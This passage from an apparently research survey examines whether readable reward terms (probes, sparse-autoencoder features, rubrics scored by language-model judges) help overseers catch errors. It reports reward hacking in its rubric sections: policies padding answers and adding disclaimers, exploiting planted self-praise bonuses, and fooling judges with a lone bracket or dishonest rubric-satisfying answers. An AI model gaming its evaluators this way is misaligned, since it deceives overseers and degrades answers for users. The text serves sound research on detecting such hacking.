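Only the first part is a change in how the policy behaves by itself. Much of the second doesn't need the new training. Prasad and colleagues report that inserting the untrained model's own retractions and corrections produced a 24.9% fall through this effect. The trained policy made almost as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its 10 points didn't come from making fewer claims.

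The probes were also cheap. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. They compared the probes with asking Gemma to rate its own retractions and corrections from 1 to 10. When each method was used to pick the best of 256 attempts, the probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those based on Gemma's ratings. The model's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that its written ratings lacked, which is a good reason to read the internals.

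In validation, the probe that flags hallucinations had an AUC of 0.94. In use, its *recall*, the share of hallucinations it caught, was 0.56 when the model inserted its corrections into the answer and 0.61 when it didn't. These figures can't be compared directly, because AUC measures how well a probe ranks examples, while recall also depends on the score threshold for raising a flag. The researchers set this threshold at 0.7 and didn't tune it. Conditions were also harder in use, since the probe had to read the trained policy's activations and rely on another probe to find the claims.

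An overseer would care more about the second figure. Out of 100 hallucinations, the system caught 56. The policy properly corrected about 12 of those, properly retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24. It never reconsidered the 44 that the system missed. About 15% of the flags were false alarms, so the system would also flag about ten true claims while catching 56 hallucinations. Someone who saw a hallucination detector score of 0.94 on a dashboard would probably expect much better results.

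Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the policy after training. When they used the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, success rates were essentially the same whether the probes read the frozen model's activations or the trained policy's. This is encouraging, because a probe can stop measuring the same thing when the model it reads changes, and here that apparently didn't happen. But the policy had never been able to gain anything by changing those activations, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if it could. The test also used only one training run.

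Gemini supplied the probes' labels and also judged the final results. If Gemini tends to accept some kind of false claim, such as a plausible date for an obscure battle, the probes would learn to accept such claims, the policy would learn to write them, and the evaluation would count them as a success. The researchers audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk. Using a different fact-checker for the evaluation would have tested more independently whether "hallucination" is an accurate name for what the probes detect.

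### Rewards built from labeled features

Each of these probes needs labeled examples of a concept someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder, which Bhalla and colleagues used to search preference data, finds features without labels, and they are named afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds a reward model called SARM from such features. The autoencoder reads activations from the middle of a language model, and the reward is the usual weighted sum, with each feature's strength as its score. The weights come from ordinary preference data, so nobody has to rate responses on each quality. The largest version scored 73.6 on a standard test of reward models, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy, at least on this test.

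Zhang and colleagues named the features last, by collecting passages that activated each one and asking GPT-4o to describe what they had in common. Some of the descriptions fit loosely. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", and its examples include both a suggestion to discuss equality and respect and an invitation to get in touch with any other questions. An overseer would probably approve of rewarding ethical considerations, but a policy might be able to collect some of that reward by ending every response with a friendly sign-off. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and its examples include a mild joke about sausages and advice on living frugally under a false name.

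The researchers also tested whether they could control the reward through a feature. They chose the one most associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for good responses to safety questions went up, and other rewards hardly changed. A change was expected, because the reward is a sum and changing a weight changes the reward by a predictable amount wherever the feature is active. The test confirms that the feature is active mainly on safe responses to safety questions, but it doesn't show what a policy would learn to write in order to activate it.

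Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to examine existing reward models. They trained two small reward models on safety preferences and looked for features that were much more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o then rated how relevant each feature was to safety, and they kept the 32 with the top rating. People who rated 500 randomly chosen features gave more than 80% of them the same score as GPT-4o. These raters saw the same sample passages as GPT-4o, so their agreement isn't evidence that the passages were representative.

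Their stronger evidence comes from retraining. They used the 32 features to find the preference pairs that most encouraged safety, reversed 5% of the preference labels, and trained a new reward model. The smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score on ordinary chat stayed about the same. Reversing 5% of the labels at random had almost no effect on safety. Removing the 4% of pairs that ranked worst on the features raised the safety score to 94.2. Such a targeted drop in safety would be very unlikely if most of these features had been wrongly labeled "safety". This supports the feature labels as a group, although any one of them could still be wrong.

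The list of features also depends on how much data the autoencoder was trained on. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million word fragments reconstructed a model's activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features closely matched features of the other. With 50 million, the share rose to 29%. Two teams could therefore give an overseer different lists of named features for the same model, and both lists might pass standard checks.

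### When a breakdown doesn't predict a change

In SARM, the features feed straight into the final sum, so their contributions show exactly how the reward would change if someone changed a weight. This isn't true of parts deeper inside a reward model. Most reward models calculate their score from the last layer's activations as r = w · h + b, which is a linear probe without the final σ. Each layer adds something to h, so *attribution* can divide the reward exactly among the parts of the network. The *reward-lens* library does this, and can also test each part by replacing its activations with those from a worse response and recalculating the reward.

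The two methods disagreed about which parts of the network mattered most. In the reward model Skywork, attribution gave the last three layers most of the credit for helpfulness. But when the library's developer replaced activations, the first two layers had the biggest effects and the last few had almost none. Across 64 parts of the network, the two methods' rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, which scores named dimensions and weights them by context.

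This is because everything later in the network depends on the first layers, while other parts can often make up for a change to a late layer. An overseer who used attribution to decide which part to fix would therefore probably fix the wrong one. The evidence is thin because each model was tested on only one pair of responses for each of three qualities. The developer hasn't yet run the library's version for autoencoder features, so nobody knows whether attribution to named features inside these models is any more reliable.

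The library can also add a named concept to a reward model's activations and measure the effect on the reward. In Skywork, each of six concepts raised the reward steadily as more of it was added, but this does not show that the concepts are named correctly. Adding "confidence" raised the reward by 0.77 per unit, and adding "hedging", which is close to its opposite, raised it by 0.71. The other four concepts had similar effects. The six directions may well share a property that Skywork rewards but none of their names describe, such as general fluency.

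### Are neurons clearer than researchers thought?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers believed that individual neurons were too polysemantic to interpret. Several 2026 works challenge that belief. The boldest is *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay that Cammarata, of Goodfire, presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples. In the last layer of an early image model, almost no neurons seemed interpretable. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

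Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls neurons sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers outside the company, reports that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features.

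If this holds up, it would help with the last few problems. A neuron is part of the model, so an overseer wouldn't need to worry that a different autoencoder would have produced a different list. They could also look up which neurons a probe relies on, much as Yoo and Skapars did with their 100 directions.

The number of neurons may still be a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word fragment grew about twentyfold. The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability partly to anticipate bad behavior in unexpected situations,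 but a neuron's description comes from the situations researchers happened to examine.

The most careful claim comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, while most earlier work looked at what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One of their examples is a neuron that pushes a model toward the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the Gospel writer John.

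That neuron has a clear function, but it would make a confusing reward term. A scorer uses the neuron's activation, so it depends on which inputs activate the neuron, and this one responds to password cracking as well as the Bible. Shone and Dunlap accept that neurons often respond to several unrelated inputs. Their finding is useful for understanding how a model produces its answers, but less useful for scoring those answers with a neuron.

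In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. So for now, a designer may have to choose between a scorer that is easier to read and one that is more accurate.

The deception probes failed largely because the instructions and scenarios used to train them differed in ways that had little to do with deception. Even perfectly clear neurons wouldn't have prevented those failures. Clearer neurons might make such a mistake easier to find afterwards, but someone would still have to check what the probe detects rather than rely on its name.

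## Reward terms scored by language-model judges

A language-model judge reads the criterion it applies, so a judged term is more likely than a probe to measure what its name describes, at least at the start of training. It is less clear whether this still holds once a policy starts learning to get high scores from the judge. Gaebler and colleagues couldn't test this because their models learned from a fixed pool of responses. Other researchers tested it in 2026 with policies that generated their own responses.

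### From a rubric to an update

Training on a rubric repeats five steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt, such as a parent's question about a child's nosebleed. The prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, which the policy doesn't see.
2. The policy writes several responses, often 16.
3. A judge decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a weighted total.
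5. Training compares each total with the average for that prompt, and makes above-average responses more likely.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues used so that it covers criteria with negative weights:

reward = (weights of good things included + sizes of the weights of bad things avoided) / (sizes of all the weights)

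Suppose the nosebleed rubric gives 5 points for saying to pinch the soft part of the nose, 3 for saying how long to pinch it and 2 for saying when to get medical help. It also has a weight of −4 on telling the child to tilt their head back, which can make them swallow blood. The sizes of the weights add up to 14. Four invented responses might score as follows:

| Response | Pinch (5) | How long (3) | When to get help (2) | Avoids tilting (4) | Reward | Advantage |
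|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.79 | +0.99 |
| B | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.71 | +0.55 |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | 0.64 | +0.11 |
| D | yes | no | no | no | 0.36 | −1.65 |

A response's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. Response B includes the harmful advice but still scores above the group's average, so training makes it more likely. The judge in this setup also writes a short explanation of each verdict, which an overseer can read.

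Developers mostly use rubrics for tasks that have no answer key. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also describes using rubrics alongside an answer key, for instance to penalize faulty reasoning behind a correct answer to a math problem.

### Wrong credit under a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B four times, twice on medical questions and twice on science questions. For each subject, they used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in one run and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in the other. A reference panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked the same responses against the same criteria but did not affect training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while the strong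 judge agreed on 92% in each subject.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge now considered met but hadn't at the previous check. They then calculated an *exploitation rate*:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If a policy newly earns credit on 20 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 13 of those credits, the rate is 65%. A credit counts as correct if even one panel member approves it, so the researchers treat the rate as a lower bound.

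| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The chatbot that learned to give precise-sounding advice about dogs and grapes was a hypothetical example, but the runs with the weak judge followed much the same pattern. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on medical questions and rose by about 25 points.

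The policies' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, support the panel's verdicts. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, although the weak judge's own scores rose throughout. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

The panel can be wrong. On a set of responses marked by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts. The strong judge scored 80, so some of its credits that the panel rejected may have been right. The weak judge scored about 75, only a few points lower, but during training it gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong judge. A developer who vets judges on a fixed set of responses could easily underestimate this difference.

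### How the judges went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about what the training judge had failed to enforce. The researchers grouped these sentences into three main types of error. The examples here are invented:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for pinching the nose and leaning forward, and the response mentions only pinching. |
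| Crediting something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against tilting the head back, and the response just says to stay calm and sit upright. |
| Accepting something related or too general | 29.4% | The criterion asks for pinching the soft part of the nose, and the response says to press the bony bridge. |

The bridge-of-the-nose example is a case of *concept substitution*, in which a judge accepts a related concept in place of the one named. Skeptics about names would worry about this error most. Pressing the bridge of the nose sounds like the right advice, but it won't stop the bleeding. If a judge credits it, the policy may learn to recommend it, which would be a clear case of concept drift. Concept substitution accounted for about 8% of the wrong credits. In another 21%, the judge checked only that the response was on the right general topic.

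In most of the other errors, the judges enforced a criterion too loosely. Their instructions required every part of a criterion to be met, but the most common error, at 33%, was accepting one of two required elements as enough. Rubric writers may be able to reduce this by splitting such criteria in two.

The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges, for both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics in general, rather than from weaknesses specific to one model. However, GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions and may have described different errors in similar words.

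This is good evidence that separate verdicts help people diagnose reward hacking. With a single overall rating, the researchers could still have seen the training judge's scores diverge from the panel's, but they couldn't have listed which requirements the judge had wrongly credited. The verdicts alone didn't expose the errors, because a wrong credit looked just like a right one and the weak judge's totals were at or near their highest when training ended. The researchers found the errors by having a second set of judges grade everything again.

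### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric doesn't mention what is wrong with it. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the responses without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

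| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average response had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, apparently because the rubrics mostly rewarded additions. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should include, but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

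During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for things to include and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for things to avoid. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

The preference for the original model may be somewhat exaggerated, because the panel, when judging without the rubric, had instructions to rank a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. The trained policy's longer answers contained more false claims, but also more claims overall. Meeting more of the criteria for including information had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false.

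Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence about the weights is only correlational. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, deliberately produced a similar failure in a setting where they could calculate the true reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. One of their scorers checked whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision, but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its measured reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. A language-model judge did no harm in the same setting, so policies don't always exploit judges.

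An overseer reading the medical verdicts would probably not have noticed the padding, because so few criteria concerned it. Reading the rubrics might have helped more. The 90.2% figure depends only on the criteria and their weights, so someone could have calculated it before training and asked what would stop the policy from writing far too much. This calculation isn't possible with an opaque reward model. But the overseer has to think of sorting the criteria that way, and the researchers did it to explain a failure they had already found.

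### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true quality of each response, and a judge may have several biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant one known bias at a time. One judge scores a response against the rubric, and another checks whether it has some irrelevant feature:

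training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The four features were certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, and praise for the response itself. For each feature, Wang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on two sets of prompts, one from HealthBench and one from VerInstruct, which tests whether models follow instructions. In six of the eight settings, the training reward kept rising while the rubric score leveled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare there for the model to learn from the bonus in time.

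They dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures had passed set thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478:

| Prompts | Feature | Onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
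| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how closely a feature went with good work during the first 60 steps:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful responses / odds of the feature in unsuccessful responses

For example, if 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be about 0.54. When a feature is at least as common in good responses as in bad ones, training for quality doesn't suppress it, and the bonus soon makes it spread. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, so training for quality at first worked against it. Within each set of prompts, features with higher ratios took hold earlier. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the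 size of the bonus.

The late onsets matter for oversight, because someone who checked both self-praise runs at step 400 and found nothing wrong would have missed the problem. The eventual damage was large. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for one trained without any bonus and 42.8 for the original model. (Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the onset in training logs, which the next section covers.)

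Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied flaws that judges already had. Some judges accept a lone curly bracket, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a math problem. The researchers predicted which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first by estimating how much wrong credit each would earn at the start:

wrong credits per step = responses per step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

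With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and fools the judge 90% of the time is wrongly credited about 2.3 times per step. One that appears in 4% and fools the judge 60% of the time is wrongly credited about 6.1 times, so the policy should learn to exploit it first, even though the judge catches it more often. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest expected number of wrong credits, while in only six was it the one with the highest judge error rate.

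The patterns were so rare on their own that the researchers had to add them to the policy's earlier training data, and grading a math answer is simpler than grading against a rubric. Still, the result suggests that an overseer should sample what the policy tends to write as well as test the judge by itself.

### Changing the criteria at every step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, blame part of the problem on rubrics that never change. Many criteria, such as "well-organized", are generic and recur across prompts. A policy can satisfy that criterion on every prompt by opening with a neat summary, whatever the rest of the answer says.

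Their remedy removes a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. Each step uses the same remaining criteria for all responses to a prompt, so their totals stay comparable. The judge still marks the full rubric, so overseers don't lose any information.

The researchers trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the models on other benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. For the largest models, dropping half of the criteria had these effects:

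| Measure | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 50% dropout | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score from the stronger judge | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Average score late in training | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout made little difference to the best score, but it slowed the decline afterwards. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse medical results than dropping none, possibly because the remaining criteria didn't cover everything that matters in an answer.

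The medical gains are less certain than the science ones. The largest gain was three points, from a run of the four-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2%. A second run with the same settings scored 23.1%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. Nearly all the other results come from single runs.

Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If two criteria in a rubric reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, the policy still earns something for the shortcut. Dropping the two as a block raises that 25% to 50%. This version did better in all six main comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. But one of those comparisons used a medical setting that the researchers ran twice, and in the earlier pair of runs ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

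### Knowing when to stop

Since dropout barely changed the best scores, stopping training at the right moment might have worked about as well. The training judge's scores can't identify that moment, and a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, let it write ten responses to each prompt, and calculate how probable the policy considers each response with and without the rubric:

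gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

The gap is an average over word fragments. If a fragment has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, it contributes ln(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then leveled off or reversed, while the judge's scores kept rising. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

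The gap can suggest when to stop, but it doesn't show which criterion has gone wrong. It also can't detect what the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to follow the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

### Attacking the rubric before training

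A separate team tries to find omissions before they affect a policy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a rubric written by a language model. Their method, RubricArmor, then repeats three steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacking model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge checks that the defect is real.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks.

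In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks where the answer places Paris.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics gave the better of two responses a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics were barely longer than the unrepaired ones. When the attacking model only described possible defects, without writing a response, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Repairs therefore seem to work better when they start from an actual bad response that earns full marks, which is also what skeptics tell overseers to look for.

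Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures. They did best on every measure that corrects for length and style, which the researchers call indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The method still depends on a judge that can recognize each defect, and a mistaken judge could make a rubric worse.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, measured how often rubrics written by language models have such weaknesses. Each task supplies documents and requires a conclusion they can't support. One requires the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", because no trials existed. A response that claimed 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest response that explained that the documents gave no basis for a figure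 scored 36.

The researchers count a rubric as exploited if an attacking model can write a dishonest response that scores at least as high as an honest one. This happened on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Attacks on those 45 tasks never succeeded against reference rubrics based on a record of what the documents did and didn't support, so good rubrics for these tasks are possible. When the researchers told three of the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence, attacks on the difficult tasks succeeded less often, but still 22% to 49% of the time.

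These percentages depend heavily on which model decides whether a response is dishonest. When the researchers changed only that model for the same set of 45 rubrics, responses and scores, the share exploited went from 33.3% to 75.6%, and with a third model it was 66.7%. Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rates might also change with a different panel, though requiring all three members to agree makes the rates more conservative.

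The mistake in the ivermectin rubric was in plain English, and a careful reader would probably have noticed it. But the science data in the dropout experiments had 29,418 prompts with about 27 criteria each, or nearly 800,000 criteria in total, and nobody is likely to read them all.

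## Whether overseers catch more errors with named terms

Nobody appears to have directly compared overseers who see named reward terms with overseers who see only a single number. The closest evidence comes from readable rewards that turned out to have serious faults, and from studies that measured related outcomes, such as how well people understood an agent.

### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

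Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. The rewards had readable terms for factors such as collisions and distance from the center of the lane. For nine of the papers, the reviewers could calculate the total reward for two simple cases: a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes, and a car that stays parked. The crash received the higher total in seven of the nine.

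Suppose, for example, that a car earns 1 point per kilometer and loses 10 for a crash. On a 50-kilometer journey, crashing halfway earns 25 − 10 = 15 points, while staying parked earns nothing. Both terms look sensible, and the problem appears only when someone adds them up for a whole trip.

The reviewers also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward would prefer to leave it parked. The two options are equally good when

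G(parked) = p × G(safe arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip and p is the share of trips that end safely. If the invented crash penalty is 100 points, a crash halfway scores −75 and a safe arrival scores 50, so p is 0.6. That means three safe trips for every two crashes, or one crash per 100 kilometers. With this reward, a penalty of 500,000 points would be needed to demand 500,000 kilometers between crashes. Someone who read "−100 for a crash" beside "+1 per kilometer" could easily think that the reward took crashes seriously.

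By the reviewers' rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine rewards would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 have. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Designers might avoid a heavy crash penalty because it can teach an unskilled car never to move. To prevent this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves.

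Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded behavior that the designers thought would lead to good driving, a practice called *reward shaping*. One reward penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The reviewers examined eight of these papers closely. None separated the shaping rewards from the actual goals, and only two mentioned using shaping.

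So experts can miss serious faults in readable rewards they wrote themselves. Some may have known about the faults and accepted them to help the car learn, but few of the papers discuss this. Outside readers would have struggled to check the rewards for faults, since only one of the ten papers the reviewers studied most closely described its reward and training setup in full.

The review also supports the case for legibility, because it found the faults with simple arithmetic, without training a car. An opaque reward model could have scored the same two trips, but it wouldn't have shown how large the crash penalty needed to be. Readable terms evidently made the check easier but didn't ensure that anyone did it.

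### Tuning by trial and error

The designers may have missed the faults because of how they worked. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied. This process catches faults that show up in the policy's behavior during those trials. The reviewers warn that it can also overfit the reward to one algorithm and a short training run, so the reward may fail with another algorithm or a longer run.

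*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Booth and colleagues for the claim that reward design is error-prone even for experts. It also compares methods that use language models to design rewards. One method, Eureka, shows the model how each named component of the reward changes during training. For a robot that must press a button, the components include "reach", "press" and "center", and the model uses their scores to revise the reward.

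The comparison shows why an overseer might want a breakdown, though it doesn't test whether one helps the model notice hacking. Of 67 policies trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of these nine and judged that all moved unnaturally. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backward earned a similar reward. Anyone watching could have seen that something was wrong without reading any scores.

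Video was less useful when the fault was invisible. On a set of robot patient-care tasks, the raters' judgments of whether a task was complete correlated only weakly with the benchmark score (0.36). One robot earned a high score for scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A named term for contact force would have given an overseer information missing from the video.

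### What people learn from reward breakdowns

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to measuring error detection. The researchers showed 124 people with no background in AI an agent playing a simple strategy game. At each of 14 points, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw only the game, a second also saw maps of which parts of the game most influenced the agent's choices, a third saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both maps and bars.

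The reward bars divided the agent's forecast of its future score into six named types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation s, and each numbered Q is the part from one type of reward.

People who saw the bars described the agent's decision-making better, on average, than people who didn't, but they weren't consistently better at predicting its moves. At one decision point, everyone who had seen only the bars predicted wrongly. At three others, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both complained that there was too much to take in.

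The agent also had a fault that Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". It predicted large penalties for damaging its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It learned its forecasts while sometimes making random moves, which occasionally hit friendly units, and the forecasts still included those accidents after the random moves stopped. All eight participants who pointed this out had seen the reward bars. If the bars made no difference and half the participants saw them, the chance of this would be about 0.3%.

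This is evidence that a named breakdown can help people notice a fault nobody has told them about. But the fault was in the forecasts, which only the bars displayed. The agent almost never attacked its own side, so participants who didn't see the bars had little chance of noticing the fault. Only about one in eight of those who did see them mentioned it. The researchers had asked people to describe the agent, not to look for faults, and they didn't count false reports of faults.

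In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested only whether people understood agents' priorities. They showed highway-driving agents to 127 people and Pac-Man agents to 159, and asked which of two rewards each agent prioritized. Participants saw either a sample of typical moments or a selection of important ones, with or without reward bars. The bars improved accuracy in both games.

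The benefit was clear for an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants with reward bars identified its priorities correctly 55% of the time when they saw important moments and 44% when they saw typical ones. Without the bars, the figures were 26% and 18%. The groups without bars also watched short videos instead of still images, so the bars weren't the only difference. In the highway study, people without the bars were about as confident as people with them, so an overseer's confidence may not show whether a display is helping.

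The Pac-Man agents also show why reading a reward differs from reading these bars. One agent earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. Someone reading those numbers would probably expect it to chase ghosts, but it focused on normal pills because the maze contained so many of them. Septon and colleagues had to watch full games and inspect the agents' forecasts to determine their priorities. Sanneman and Shah (2021) similarly argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people may understand every feature and weight in a reward and still be unable to work out what behavior it calls for.

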